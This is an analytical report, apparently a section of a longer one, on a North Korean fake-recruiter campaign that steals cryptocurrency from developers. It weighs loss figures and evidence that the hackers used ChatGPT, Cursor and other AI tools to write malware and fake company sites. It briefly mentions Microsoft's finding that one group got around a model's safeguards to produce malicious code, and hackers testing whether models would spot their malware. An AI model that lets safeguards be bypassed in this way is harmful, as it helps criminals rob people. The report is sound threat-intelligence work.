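gHale, Starks and Greig do not mention HexagonalRodent in their accounts of the advisory. Greig separately cites Expel's findings about "a similar campaign" that used the same malware. The infections in the advisory date from December 2025 to July 2026. That period includes the three months for which Hutchins published wallet data, so some of HexagonalRodent's victims may be among those infected.

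HexagonalRodent is probably part of what the governments call WaterPlum, since it targets the same people in the same way with the same malware. If so, it may also answer to the 313 General Bureau. But WaterPlum is a large campaign, and the assessment that the bureau runs it does not establish who gives orders to each team within it. Hutchins does not say which department runs HexagonalRodent, and he says outsiders cannot see how North Korea's military and intelligence teams are organised.

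## What the $12 million figure measures

The $12 million figure comes from the exposed tracker database. Hutchins added up the value of the wallets that the group entered in the tracker between 1 January and 31 March 2026. He concluded that the group had copied "public keys for wallets holding a total of up to $12 million". Public keys alone cannot move money, so the figure measures the value exposed to the group. Hutchins could not establish how much the group took.

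The $12 million figure is the total value of the wallets whose details the malware copied. A wallet holding $3,000 adds $3,000 to the total, whether the thieves emptied it, tried and failed, or never tried.

Hutchins does not explain the words "up to". He was unsure when the group's software recorded each wallet's starting balance. It may have done so when the malware copied the wallet's details or when the wallet first appeared in the tracker. The date affects the dollar value because cryptocurrency prices can change a lot in a week.

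The group may also have stolen money that the $12 million figure leaves out. The figure covers only three months, and Expel's investigation began with an infection in October 2025. The malware also collects passwords, some of which might give the hackers access to a victim's exchange account. Exchanges hold the money in these accounts in their own wallets, so the tracker would probably have missed any stolen this way.

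### Why Expel could not measure the losses

Hutchins tried to work out how much the group had stolen but found it "essentially impossible", partly because the tracker contained no private keys. The group may have kept them elsewhere, but Expel could not tell which wallets the group could open.

Many of the wallets also had hardware protection, according to the group's data. To take money from these, the group would have had to find the recovery phrases or trick the owners into approving transfers. Hutchins does not say how many wallets had this protection or how much money they held. Their share of the $12 million could be large, because people with a lot of cryptocurrency have more reason to buy a hardware wallet.

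Expel also couldn't simply add up the drops in the balances that the tracker showed. Lena might have spent her $3,000, or found the malware and moved the money somewhere safe, or her coins might have lost value. To tell these cases from theft, an investigator has to follow each transfer and find out who received it.

That was difficult because the wallets held thousands of different tokens on many blockchains. Each blockchain is a separate ledger, so an investigator who has followed a coin on one has to start again on the next.

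The thieves also used new wallets for most of their transfers. If they had sent everything to one address, Expel could have looked up every payment to it and counted the victims. A new wallet has no history that links it to anyone, so when Lena's $3,000 moves to one, the blockchain record looks much the same whether she or a thief created the wallet.

Expel had 26,584 wallets to consider and no list of which ones the thieves had robbed. A theft from an exchange is easier to start investigating, because investigators know whose money was taken and when.

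### The money that reached a North Korean address

Hutchins found that funds from at least 13 of the wallets eventually reached an Ethereum address that he describes as a known North Korean one. This is the best published evidence that the group's victims lost money as well as data. Those 13 wallets are about one in every 2,000 in the database, but this share can't be used to estimate how many the group emptied, because Hutchins could trace so few of the transfers.

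The address dates from 2023 and has received more than $1.1 million, including around $500,000 in a single month. Hutchins does not know whether only this campaign used the address, so some of the money may have come from people whom HexagonalRodent never contacted. He also does not say how much came from the 13 wallets or in which month the address received the $500,000.

The group could also have stolen more than $1.1 million, since it may have sent stolen money to other addresses. Based on Expel's findings, the group stole some money from these wallets, but no more than about $12 million if the tracker's values are right. Hutchins does not estimate where in that range the total falls.

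### Why the averages mislead

The database listed 26,584 wallets on 2,726 infected computers, or almost ten wallets per computer. The $12 million averages about $4,400 per computer and $450 per wallet. It may be quite wrong to infer from these averages that the campaign exposed modest savings on many machines.

Hutchins publishes the totals by month and by team, but not how the money was spread among victims. A few rich victims could account for most of it, or a few thousand dollars each might be typical. Help Net Security's example of a likely target was a developer with $400,000 in a software wallet. Thirty such developers would account for the whole $12 million, even if the wallets on the other 2,696 computers were empty.

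Many of the wallets may well have been empty. Web3 developers often create wallets to test their software, and one wallet program can manage many addresses. The tracker had a page called "Addresses", so some of the 26,584 entries may belong to the same person. In that case, the average per wallet would be lower than the average per person.

The counts of wallets and computers may also cover a longer period than the $12 million does. Hutchins ties the money to the first three months of 2026 but doesn't date the counts. If the group infected half of the computers before January and took the $12 million only from the other half, the average would be about $8,800 per computer instead of $4,400.

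Hutchins inferred the number of computers, 2,726, from the computer names and internet addresses in the database. He does not say how he counted a laptop whose internet address changed between home and a café, or two machines with the same default name. Such cases probably would not change the scale of the campaign, but the number is approximate. The figure is also for computers rather than people, and some developers own more than one.

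### The September 2026 advisory

In September 2026, governments warned about WaterPlum, the wider campaign to which HexagonalRodent probably belongs, and published a sum close to the $12 million figure. According to *North Korean Attackers Hit 30,000 Devices and Steal $10.7m* (Mascellino, 2026), their advisory put the amount transferred to North Korea at at least 1.7 billion yen ($10.7 million) and dated the activity from around December 2025 to July 2026.

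Greig reported "more than $10.5 million" stolen, which is compatible with $10.7 million. The difference may come from rounding or from the exchange rate.

The similar sums measure different things:

| | HexagonalRodent, from Hutchins | WaterPlum, from the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers or devices | 2,726 | at least 30,000 |
| Wallets | 26,584 with details copied | over 7,000 with funds or credentials taken |
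| Money | up to $12 million exposed | at least $10.7 million transferred |
| Dates given | January to March 2026, for the money | about December 2025 to July 2026, for the activity |

Two sources describe the advisory's sum differently, but in both, the hackers had the money and could spend it. gHale reports that WaterPlum's hackers transferred it to North Korea. *警察庁、北朝鮮 WaterPlum：ウォータープラムとIT労働者の実態を公表* (三村, 2026), an account of the Japanese police announcement, describes it as cryptocurrency sent to wallets that WaterPlum controls.

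It is less certain that all of the money was stolen from wallets. The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026) treats the whole sum as stolen from victims, as does Greig. But some WaterPlum hackers also earn money from IT work, and gHale's and 三村's wording both allow for the possibility that some of the sum was income from that work.

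The two sets of figures conflict most clearly in their wallet counts. If HexagonalRodent is part of WaterPlum, one part of the campaign copied the details of nearly four times as many wallets as the governments counted for the whole campaign. The governments found about one wallet for every four devices, while Hutchins found almost ten per computer.

The figures most likely differ because Hutchins and the governments counted differently. Hutchins had the group's own list, which includes wallets for which the group may have had only a public key. The governments counted wallets that had lost funds or credentials, and a public key is not a credential. The governments also gave minimums, which may leave out victims they did not know about.

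The $10.7 million is a minimum for the whole campaign, so it is consistent with almost any loss from HexagonalRodent's thefts. If the group had emptied every wallet and stolen $12 million, WaterPlum's total would still fit "at least $10.7 million". If the group had stolen only $50,000, other WaterPlum teams could have brought in the rest, and the advisory would still be correct.

A figure for WaterPlum's thefts could show that HexagonalRodent stole less than $12 million only if it were a maximum, fell below $12 million and covered the same months. Confirming that HexagonalRodent stole $12 million would require a separate count of its thefts. The governments published neither such a maximum nor a separate count.

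Some press reports make the two sums seem to conflict. gHale and Starks both leave out the words "at least", and Starks writes of "nearly $11 million". Because the $12 million for one subgroup is more than that total, a reader could conclude that Expel had exaggerated. Starks also writes that the money came from the 7,000 wallets, whereas gHale lists the wallets and the transfers as separate findings.

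The advisory makes it more believable that fake job interviews bring in millions of dollars, because the governments found large sums that had reached the hackers. It doesn't show how much of it HexagonalRodent's teams brought in.

### How "exposed" became "stolen"

Expel's own summary may have started the confusion between copying wallets and stealing the money in them. It describes "as much as $12M worth of cryptocurrency wallets" as exfiltrated, and adds that hardware protection may limit the damage. In computer security, exfiltrating something means copying it out of a victim's system while the owner keeps the original, but in ordinary English, taking a wallet means taking the money in it.

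The Record's headline, *North Korean hackers siphon more than $12 million from crypto users*, presented the exposed value as stolen and changed "up to $12 million" to "more than $12 million". The article kept "up to" but attributed to Hutchins the statement that the group "stole" the money. It also described the malware as a way to extract funds from all 26,584 wallets. Hutchins confirmed that money from 13 of them had reached a North Korean address, and he thought the group would probably be unable to drain wallets with hardware protection.

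Five months later, in an article about the WaterPlum advisory, Greig again wrote that the hackers in the April case "stole up to $12 million".

*North Korean Hackers Use AI Tools to Steal $12 Million in Cryptocurrency*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, gives the loss as "approximately $12 million" from over 2,000 victims. Expel's findings are equally consistent with a loss of $100,000, but "approximately" suggests that somebody measured the loss and that the true amount is close to $12 million.

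The entry's text is labelled as written by an AI model, and the page carries a notice that the text should not be treated as the OECD's official view. Someone who takes only the title or the figure from the database may miss the label and the notice.

The mistake also affects the entry's reasoning for classifying the case as an AI incident, which cites the $12 million loss as the "realized harm". The case could still qualify without that figure, since money from at least 13 wallets did reach a North Korean address. But anyone who adds up losses from the database would include $12 million that nobody has shown was lost.

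The headline "North Korean hackers target crypto wallets worth up to $12 million" would have kept both the maximum and the uncertainty about the theft without being longer.

### How large the sum is

Even if the group stole the full $12 million, the sum is small for North Korean cryptocurrency theft. At $12 million every three months, HexagonalRodent would need about 31 years to match the $1.5 billion that TraderTraitor stole from Bybit in February 2025, and about 130 years to match the $6.3 billion that Binance says it lost in October 2026.

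The sum is also small compared with lesser thefts from cryptocurrency companies. Days before Expel published its report, North Korea was accused of stealing more than $280 million from each of two cryptocurrency platforms, according to The Record. Either theft would be over 20 times the maximum for HexagonalRodent's three months. TraderTraitor stole about 48.2 billion yen from DMM Bitcoin, according to the National Police Agency's *Alert*, a joint warning by Japanese and US authorities. That is 28 times the minimum for the whole WaterPlum campaign.

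If the group stole only a tenth of the exposed $12 million, it would have made $1.2 million in three months, or about $39,000 for each of the 31 identifiers in the database, which may or may not represent 31 people.

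## What the group used AI for, and how well each use is shown

Hutchins found signs of AI in most parts of HexagonalRodent's work, from its programming to the faces of its invented executives. His strongest evidence concerns two tools the group was still developing. He has much less evidence that AI wrote the malware on the 2,726 infected computers.

| Use of AI | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
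| Writing two new tools | Leaked prompts, and emojis throughout the code | Strong |
| Asking ChatGPT technical questions | Expel's data and OpenAI's confirmation | Strong |
| Programming in Cursor | Expel's data and Cursor's response | Strong for the use, weak for what the group made with it |
| Checking its own coding tests for malware | Signs of the requests, which Expel has not published | Fairly strong |
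| Writing the program that loads the malware | Long comments and emojis | Moderate |
| Writing the original BeaverTail and OtterCookie | None | Unknown |
| Making portraits for front companies | Hutchins's judgment of the pictures | Moderate |
| Building websites for front companies | Traces of an AI design platform in one site | Strong for that site, which may belong to another group |

### Two tools and their leaked prompts

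Hutchins found two new tools that the group was testing outside a laboratory. He concluded that its members had vibe coded both entirely, meaning they had produced the software by describing it to an AI model, with little or no hand-written code. He could confirm this because someone in the group had accidentally leaked some of the prompts used to produce the code.

Prompts are better evidence of AI use than a program's style, because they record how the program was made. A person might have written code in the same style without AI.

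One of the tools was a web page for reading what victims typed. Hutchins does not describe the other. The group had not disguised the code, so he could also read its debugging messages, which show a developer what a program is doing. There were a great many of these messages, and they were full of emojis.

Hutchins published a short piece of the keyboard tool's code but none of the prompts, which would help show how skilled the hackers were. A long prompt specifying how the tool should store and send its data would suggest a capable programmer saving time, while a one-line request might have come from someone who could not have built the tool alone. A partial set of prompts also cannot prove that AI wrote every line, since someone may have corrected parts of the code by hand.

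Hutchins does not link any infection or theft to either tool, so the best-documented use of AI may have earned the group nothing by the time he published. The keyboard tool may also not have given the group a new ability, since OtterCookie could already record keystrokes in August 2025.

### ChatGPT and Cursor

There is little reason to doubt that the group used both ChatGPT and Cursor. Hutchins identified this use through telemetry, the data that Expel's systems collect automatically, though he does not explain what the data contained. He told both companies, and neither disputed the finding. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, linked a small number of accounts to the activity, and Cursor blocked a user.

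What the group made with Cursor is harder to establish. Programmers can ask Cursor's AI to write or change code, but they can also type code themselves, so having an account does not show that AI wrote a particular program. Hutchins does not say which programs the group wrote in Cursor, or whether they included the two vibe-coded tools. Help Net Security reported that the group used Cursor to develop new malware loaders. This may be right, but Hutchins's published findings do not connect Cursor to the loader.

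Other North Korean hackers probably use the same kind of product. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) lists Cursor among the tools that have likely helped several groups write, debug and disguise code.

OpenAI listed the subjects that the accounts had asked ChatGPT about, which included recovering passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, securing servers and fixing software problems. Such requests can serve legitimate and malicious purposes equally well.

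If the group had copied the encrypted private key from Lena's laptop but not the password that unlocks it, a member could ask ChatGPT how to get back into a wallet after forgetting the password. Lena would ask the same question if she had forgotten hers.

The subjects fit the group's work, which includes opening locked wallets, running servers and repairing programs. OpenAI does not say whether any of the answers helped the group open a stolen wallet.

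Help Net Security also thought ChatGPT probably helped the group deceive its targets. Neither Hutchins nor OpenAI reports this, although it would be an obvious use for people who write to strangers in a foreign language. Microsoft has seen North Korean groups use AI to pick out the skills and terms employers ask for in job advertisements and build false identities to match.

Several members also asked American AI models to check the group's own coding tests for malware, after applicants had used AI to find it. Hutchins believes they wanted to make the malware harder for such models to spot.

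### Why emojis and formal comments suggest AI

Where no prompts have leaked, researchers have to judge from the code whether the group used AI. The most important case is the loader, the small program that starts BeaverTail and OtterCookie on a victim's computer. Unlike the two tools in development, the loader was used in the attacks.

At one point the loader contained many emojis and long comments, which are notes in the code for human readers. According to Hutchins, people who write malware by hand rarely add comments, and the ones they add are short and full of slang and abbreviations. The loader's comments explained literally, step by step, what each piece of code did. AI models often write comments like these, in formal English without mistakes.

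Emojis in the code suggest that AI wrote it, because they take a person more effort to type. On most desktop computers, a programmer has to remember a keyboard shortcut or open a panel and pick each emoji by hand. Few would do that dozens of times in a program that works just as well without them, but a model can produce an emoji as easily as a word. Hutchins finds the emojis strange even in AI-written code, because they are also uncommon in the human-written code the models learned from.

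He calls these features well-known signs of AI-generated code but "not a smoking gun". AI probably had some part in the loader, but without the prompts nobody can say how large.

### Microsoft's analysis of OtterCookie

Microsoft published similar evidence about OtterCookie itself in March 2026, some weeks before Hutchins's report. The code came from Coral Sleet, Microsoft's name for a North Korean group close to the Contagious Interview campaign. It used green check marks for successful requests and red crosses for errors. One comment in Coral Sleet's code was "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", which reads like a note from an AI assistant to its user about a temporary shortcut.

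That comment is conversational, whereas Hutchins describes the typical AI comment as very formal, so tone is a poor guide to whether AI wrote the code. In both examples, however, the comments explain the code to a reader, which malware writers seldom do.

Microsoft says other signs of AI-written code include long names that restate the obvious, more separate parts than the program needs, and several terms for the same thing. Each of these also has an ordinary explanation. For instance, several people working on one program may choose different terms, and a programmer trained at a large company may divide even a small program into many parts.

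Microsoft bases its case on more than stylistic signs such as emojis. It says it has observed Coral Sleet using AI coding tools to write and improve parts of its malware and to rebuild existing parts, and that the group got around a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. Microsoft does not publish the underlying observations, so outsiders cannot check them.

How far Microsoft's finding applies to HexagonalRodent depends on how closely the group is related to Coral Sleet. Analysts on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026) described Coral Sleet as financially motivated and opportunistic, and said that North Korean operations of this kind let small groups experiment freely. That description seems to fit HexagonalRodent and its teams. But several North Korean groups have their own versions of OtterCookie, and neither Microsoft nor Hutchins says that Coral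 Sleet includes HexagonalRodent. Microsoft's finding therefore makes it more likely that AI helped with HexagonalRodent's version, but doesn't prove it.

Days later, another Microsoft team was more cautious about similar signs. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) covers FlexibleFerret, a less common program that gives attackers remote control of a victim's computer. One version combined working malware with emojis, tutorial-style comments, and placeholders where secret keys should have been. The team wrote that such features "may indicate" the use of tools that speed up development, but that they mainly reflected hackers' changing habits and their wish to work quickly. Yet the team described the code as AI-assisted in a picture caption.

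The same team found careless error handling and needless repetition in another of the campaign's programs. Either an AI model or a hurried programmer could have written code with these flaws.

### How the signs can mislead

AI may have added the comments without writing the loader. A programmer can write the code by hand and then ask a model to tidy it up, explain it for a colleague or translate the comments into English. The result would have the same long comments and perhaps the same emojis, so these signs are better evidence that the group used AI than that AI wrote the loader.

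The group may also have copied the code from elsewhere. Programmers often reuse code from tutorials and public projects, some of which contain detailed comments for beginners and some of which other people made with AI. A few symbols are less unusual in some kinds of software than Hutchins implies. Software-testing programs have long printed ticks and crosses beside their results, and a developer could carry that habit into malware.

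These explanations are plausible for an occasional check mark, so a single emoji isn't proof of AI use. They are less plausible for the loader, where Hutchins found a whole series of emojis, with every step explained.

A lack of signs is even weaker evidence, because anyone can delete comments or ask a model to leave them out. HexagonalRodent also ran its malware through a commercial obfuscator, a program that makes code very hard to read without changing what it does. Legitimate developers use the same product to protect their work from copying. It removes the comments and the original structure, and with them most of the signs Hutchins looks for. Microsoft found that the newest version of OtterCookie, which it has tracked since October 2025, was much more heavily disguised than the earlier one.

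Researchers therefore see signs of AI-written code mainly when hackers are careless. HexagonalRodent disguised BeaverTail and OtterCookie but not its two unfinished tools. The difference in evidence may partly reflect which programs Hutchins could read, not only which ones AI had written.

### Who designed the programs

The style of a program's code does not reveal who designed it, even if AI wrote every line. Coral Sleet used AI to rebuild parts of its malware, for example in a different programming language. In such a case, the model would have written the new code, but the original programmers would already have decided what the malware stole and how it worked. Someone might also ask a model for a complete design and then type the program by hand, and the code would show no sign of AI.

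Two statements from Microsoft appear to conflict. In its written analysis, Microsoft says that AI speeds up work that people direct, and that people still control malware production from start to finish. But when asked on the podcast whether hackers were already using malware written entirely by AI, an analyst identified only as Vlad H replied, "One hundred percent." The statements can both be true if a model writes all of the code while a person decides what the program should do and whether to use it.

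AI also makes it harder to recognise programmers by their habits. Vlad H recalled a colleague who could identify the group behind a piece of malware by how its author arranged the imports, the lines that list what other code a program uses. With AI, he said, a small change to the prompt can completely change how the code looks. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reached a similar conclusion from the case of a British-based criminal who sold ransomware written with Claude.

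The emojis in HexagonalRodent's loader and in Coral Sleet's OtterCookie are weak evidence that the same people wrote both, because unconnected groups may get similar code from similar models.

A program's quality is also weaker evidence of who wrote it than it used to be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns investigators that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The company had seen individuals run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. So a polished control page might be the work of an experienced developer or of a beginner with a good model. Hutchins does not say whether AI helped to write the group's other pages, such as the wallet tracker or the one for controlling victims' screens.

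### The original BeaverTail and OtterCookie

Nobody has shown who or what wrote the first versions of BeaverTail and OtterCookie. Both were in use long before Expel began its investigation in October 2025. Hutchins says he has no insight into their early development, and the copies he studied were disguised.

The malware's age gives a small clue to AI's role in writing it. BeaverTail dates from at least May 2023, when AI models could already suggest code but were much less capable than now. Vlad H said that getting a model to write a whole program without errors was really difficult in those earlier years. A model is therefore unlikely to have written the first BeaverTail on its own, although its developers may have had some help. AI could have played a larger part in later versions. Microsoft noticed Coral Sleet's work speeding up in roughly the six months before March 2026, by which time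 OtterCookie was already about a year old.

Hutchins also cites a case in which North Korean hackers registered Claude accounts. Anthropic says a hacker or group from the Contagious Interview campaign created four accounts on 22 October 2024. Its automated systems banned two at once, and the hackers abandoned the others. They never sent a prompt, so the case shows interest in AI but not use of it. Anthropic inferred from the campaign's earlier behaviour that they probably wanted to improve all three malware families. It does not connect the accounts to HexagonalRodent.

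The Record went further than this evidence, reporting that, according to Hutchins, the hackers had used AI to refine the malware code. Hutchins's own report mentions refining the malware only when it discusses the Claude accounts. The Record may have meant the members' checks of their coding tests, in which they asked models to look for malware, but Hutchins does not report that the answers led to better code.

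Hutchins describes the malware less carefully at the end of his report than in the middle. In his conclusion he calls the group's malware "AI-generated", and in a later heading he calls the malware that got past companies' security software "vibe coded", a description Help Net Security repeats. But he had confirmed vibe coding only for the two tools in development. The malware in the coding tests was BeaverTail and OtterCookie, whose origins he could not establish, along with a loader that AI probably helped to write.

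### Portraits and websites for front companies

Many of the invented executives at the group's front companies had AI-generated portraits rather than stolen photographs. An applicant who searches the web for a stolen photograph may find the real person, which can't happen with a newly generated face.

Hutchins does not explain how he recognised the AI-generated portraits. Microsoft advises investigators to look for blurred or torn edges around the face, ears and glasses, but a good generated portrait may have none. Reuse can be easier to spot. Microsoft found North Korean IT workers using slightly altered versions of the same AI-generated photograph on CVs under different names. Hutchins reports no such reuse by HexagonalRodent, so his claim about the portraits, though plausible, is hard for outsiders to check.

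The evidence for AI-built websites is more concrete. Hutchins's main example is the site of AI Health Chains, whose home page had an AI-generated background video of laboratory workers. The site loaded all its images and other files from the servers of Anima, an AI-powered website design platform, where sites built with Anima keep such files by default. This is good evidence that whoever made the site used Anima, but it does not show how much of the design they left to the AI.

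Hutchins could not confirm that AI Health Chains belonged to HexagonalRodent. The malware in AI Health Chains' coding tests does not prove that it did, because other North Korean groups use the same malware. Help Net Security left out this doubt and listed Anima among HexagonalRodent's tools.

CodePointLab's server ties the company to HexagonalRodent, but Hutchins published no evidence that its website was built with AI. He gives the site as another example of one built with AI without saying which tool its makers used or how he knew, and it had gone offline by the time he published. His report therefore includes no website with published evidence both that it was built with AI and that it belonged to HexagonalRodent.

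He says the misuse of AI design tools was not limited to Anima and that he chose AI Health Chains because it was the only site still online. He may well have seen better evidence on sites that have since disappeared. His account is also more believable because Microsoft found that Coral Sleet used AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware.

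## Two views of what AI contributed

Nobody seriously disputes that HexagonalRodent used AI, but there are two views of how much uplift it provided, meaning what attackers can do with AI that they couldn't do without it. One view is that AI let people with little skill run an effective campaign, and the other is that it sped up a scheme that already worked.

### The case that AI made up for a lack of skill

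Hutchins never sets this case out as a formal argument, but his report contains its premises:

1. HexagonalRodent's tools and methods are unsophisticated.
2. Its campaigns still infected 2,726 computers.
3. AI did some of the group's programming and helped it build front companies.
4. Most of its victims had weak defences, so the malware didn't have to be good.

If all four are true, AI may have supplied most of the skill that the campaign needed.

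To support the first premise, Hutchins compares the group with the North Korean hackers who break into large exchanges, and calls its malware "neither novel nor particularly evasive, but it is effective". The group also left a file server and a database open to the internet and leaked its own prompts. These mistakes fit this assessment, although a capable programmer in a hurry can also leave a server open. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) lists exposed servers and leftover prompts among the basic errors researchers see in many early AI-assisted attacks.

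The third premise covers more than malware. In an April 2026 interview, Aaron Walton, a threat analyst at Expel, pointed out that writing malware isn't enough to make someone a serious threat. Attackers also need a way to deliver it, servers to control it and people to run the operation (Finch, 2026, *AI malware*). HexagonalRodent used AI for some of this other work, including creating websites and invented executives. Walton also described a hacker who, working alone, used Claude to attack Mexican government bodies, a job that would otherwise have needed a team.

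Other researchers think AI can do this for complete beginners. After an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation.

The argument has a gap. Hutchins says that HexagonalRodent's tools were simple, but a skilled person may also build a simple tool if it is enough. He does not say that the group's members were unable to program, or that the campaign would have failed without AI.

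### What journalists added

Help Net Security called the group a "case in point" of less skilled attackers using AI to do what might otherwise have been beyond them. It wrote that AI had let the members do work that once required fluent language skills, sophisticated changes to code and careful management of false identities. Hutchins does not report that the members lacked any of these skills.

The same article's headline credits AI with helping to produce a "near-undetectable" attack. Hutchins attributed the lack of detection to the group's programming languages and the commercial program it used to disguise code. He thought the group had found this combination by accident.

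CybersecAsia reported that, according to "security researchers", the attackers needed less manual expertise than in older campaigns. Expel's report does not make that comparison. The AI-written summary in the OECD database called the group's members "relatively unskilled hackers", although apparently no one had assessed their skill.

These additions have some basis in Hutchins's report. He had long argued that AI would not greatly reduce the skill needed to write malware, but he ends the report by saying that this case partly refutes that view, which implies that AI did reduce the skill needed here.

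### Why Hutchins had expected AI to matter little

Hutchins has given several reasons for doubting that AI would help unskilled hackers, and HexagonalRodent is a counterexample to only one of them.

In early 2023 his main reason was that the code did not work. He had written malware for about a decade before he changed sides, and it still took him three hours to get working code out of ChatGPT, according to CyberScoop's *Reality check*. ChatGPT could write single components, such as one that encrypts files, but generally failed when he tried to combine them. He thought programmers who showed off its abilities overlooked how much they contributed themselves, and that someone with no experience "won't even know what prompts to give it".

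He gave an example that February in *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime* (MalwareTech, 2023). He had asked ChatGPT for a program to steal a browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. The program looked in the wrong place, was written for the wrong file format and didn't handle the encryption. Hutchins spotted these errors because he knew how browsers and malware work, while a beginner would have seen only that the program failed.

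The same article also argues that beginners don't need AI. Anyone who wants malware can find thousands of ready-made examples through a web search or pay someone on a hacking forum to write it. Criminals who need good English can use Google Translate or hire a cheap freelancer.

Hutchins did think AI might help in one area, large operations that mostly involve talking to people, such as troll farms and tech support scams, provided it stayed cheaper than hiring workers in developing countries. Fake recruiters do similar work, so this prediction may fit HexagonalRodent better than anything he wrote about malware.

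Others disagreed at the time. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the code was not that good but would improve, and that it already gave less skilled hackers new capabilities (*ChatGPT-Written Malware*, Schneier on Security, 2023). Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CyberScoop he worried that ChatGPT might guide people through a break-in using existing tools, without any new malware.

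By 2026 Hutchins had shifted his argument mainly to detection. In the April interview, he described testing AI models while pretending to have different levels of skill. When he posed as a beginner, he tended to get malware that did not work. When he posed as someone who could code a bit, he got malware that relied on common tricks and would probably be stopped by antivirus software. When he used all his expertise, the models helped him do his usual work a little faster.

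He thought the middle result followed from how language models work. His report sets out the reasoning:

1. A language model predicts likely text from patterns in its training data.
2. The more widely people have documented a malware technique, the more often it is likely to appear in that data, so the model will favour it.
3. The better documented a technique is, the more likely security software is to detect it.
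4. Malware that security software detects usually fails.
5. AI-written malware will therefore usually fail, unless a skilled developer tells the model which techniques to avoid.

Hutchins leaves the fourth step unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

### What he changed his mind about

HexagonalRodent is a counterexample to the fourth step. It attacks individuals, few of whom have EDR (endpoint detection and response), the software that companies use to watch their computers for malicious behaviour. Malware that would fail in a well-protected company can therefore succeed against a freelancer's laptop. Hutchins says that most personal computers run no antimalware products, but this is an exaggeration, since Windows and macOS both come with basic protection.

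The theory's first three steps still hold. Hutchins found nothing new in the group's malware, as the theory predicts, so he calls the theory only partly refuted and the group "an important edge case".

He was more surprised that leading EDR products at first missed the malware on a few work computers. He suspects that they did not monitor Node.js and Python well. The malware was written in these languages, which are rare in malware but common in developers' work. If so, it escaped detection because it looked like a developer's normal work. This case does not refute the third step of his theory, even though the security software was running, because the theory concerns techniques that such software is well equipped to recognize.

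Hutchins's revision also leaves his other two arguments untouched. One is that beginners who use AI get malware that doesn't work, which would be a problem whether or not their victims have antivirus software. So either HexagonalRodent's members were not beginners, or AI models had become good enough to make up for their inexperience. The other is that ready-made malware makes AI unnecessary, which fits this group unusually well because it had three established malware families to use.

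Hutchins changed his mind less than his heading, "self-refutation", might suggest. In an interview eight days before the report came out, he rated the threat from AI malware at three out of ten for current models and five for those of the next two years. Walton gave it a six. Hutchins already knew about HexagonalRodent by then, because he mentioned a forthcoming article on a state group's AI-written malware, which was almost certainly this report. His low rating is consistent with the revision because the host had introduced the question as being about the risk to organisations, and HexagonalRodent mostly attacks individuals.

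Hutchins's view has not changed much further since. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026), he still argues that AI automates well-documented techniques and that most attackers have not adopted it. He says they can buy criminal services that work better and cost less than anything they would build with AI. The article is mainly about attacks on company networks and does not mention HexagonalRodent.

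Expel has also continued to repeat Hutchins's older position. A month after the report, Scholes wrote in *AI malware* (2026), an article on Expel's website, that low-skilled attackers get low-quality results from AI, but did not mention the exception. The article draws on the April interview, so it isn't evidence that Hutchins withdrew his revision. Scholes's overall view is that AI lets more people carry out attacks but doesn't let the best attackers do anything fundamentally new.

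### The case that AI sped up a scheme that already worked

Nobody has published this case as a reply to Hutchins. It rests on the history of the fake interviews, OpenAI's comment on the group and Microsoft's broader research on North Korean hackers.

The history is probably the best support for this view. The Contagious Interview campaign was under way within about a month of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and TraderTraitor had used fake interviews before then. North Korean hackers therefore worked out the essentials of the scheme with little or no help from AI.

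HexagonalRodent's members may still have needed AI to run the scheme. The people who devised it may have been better programmers than those who use it now.

OpenAI's comment suggests that the group used ChatGPT only for occasional technical help, much as any programmer might. The company described "limited ChatGPT usage rather than sustained or broad malware development activity" and said it had found no "novel capabilities" in the conversations.

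But OpenAI could speak only about its own models, and the group may have done most of its AI-assisted programming with other tools, such as Cursor.

In March 2026, Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" for work that people still direct. It saves malware developers who already have a working method effort on fixing errors and adapting code to new environments. For example, a team with an old version of OtterCookie could use AI to update it without needing the AI to invent anything.

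The company's October report, as summarised by IntelFusions, gives more concrete examples. In one week in June 2026, TraderTraitor posed as recruiters for three different fake companies, each with its own web domains and social media profiles. Another North Korean group, Onyx Sleet, created more than 100 files to lure its targets, dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft concluded that people still directed North Korean operations, and IntelFusions described the change as old goals "executed far faster". TraderTraitor was stealing huge sums before it had such tools, so for that group, at least, AI seems to have sped up the work more than it substituted for skill.

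HexagonalRodent could also have done much of its AI-assisted work in other ways. It used stolen photographs for some of its invented executives, and it could have hired a web designer for the front companies and a freelancer to correct its English.

Hutchins said in the April interview that attackers write their malware in advance, so a target is no worse off if the work took three hours instead of three months. That seems right for a program that the group writes once and uses for a year, but it is less convincing for front companies, which the group has to replace once an applicant exposes them. If AI cuts the time needed to replace one from three weeks to two days, the group can spend much more of its time reaching victims.

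Microsoft's research also partly supports the view that AI makes up for missing skill. In the same March article, the company writes that AI lowers the technical barrier for less sophisticated hackers who need to set up hidden servers, and that it lets hackers update their malware faster without deep expertise at every stage.

### What each party has to gain

Expel sells services that detect and respond to attacks, so it benefits from a story in which mediocre hackers get past leading security products, especially as Hutchins adds that the products' failure led Expel to build its own detection. But playing down AI can also help Expel sell its services. The page with the April interview, which dismisses most claims about AI malware as hype, ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

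Hutchins, however, had argued publicly for years that AI would not do this, so his admission went against his personal interest and is more credible. It is less clear how much of the report's wording is his own. In September he complained on MalwareTech that marketing departments add flimsy claims to most security companies' research, though he did not say this had happened to his report.

OpenAI sells the model that the hackers used, so it has a reason to describe the use as limited. It is also best placed to know how the hackers used the model, because it can examine their conversations. It has not published those conversations, so outsiders cannot check its description against them.

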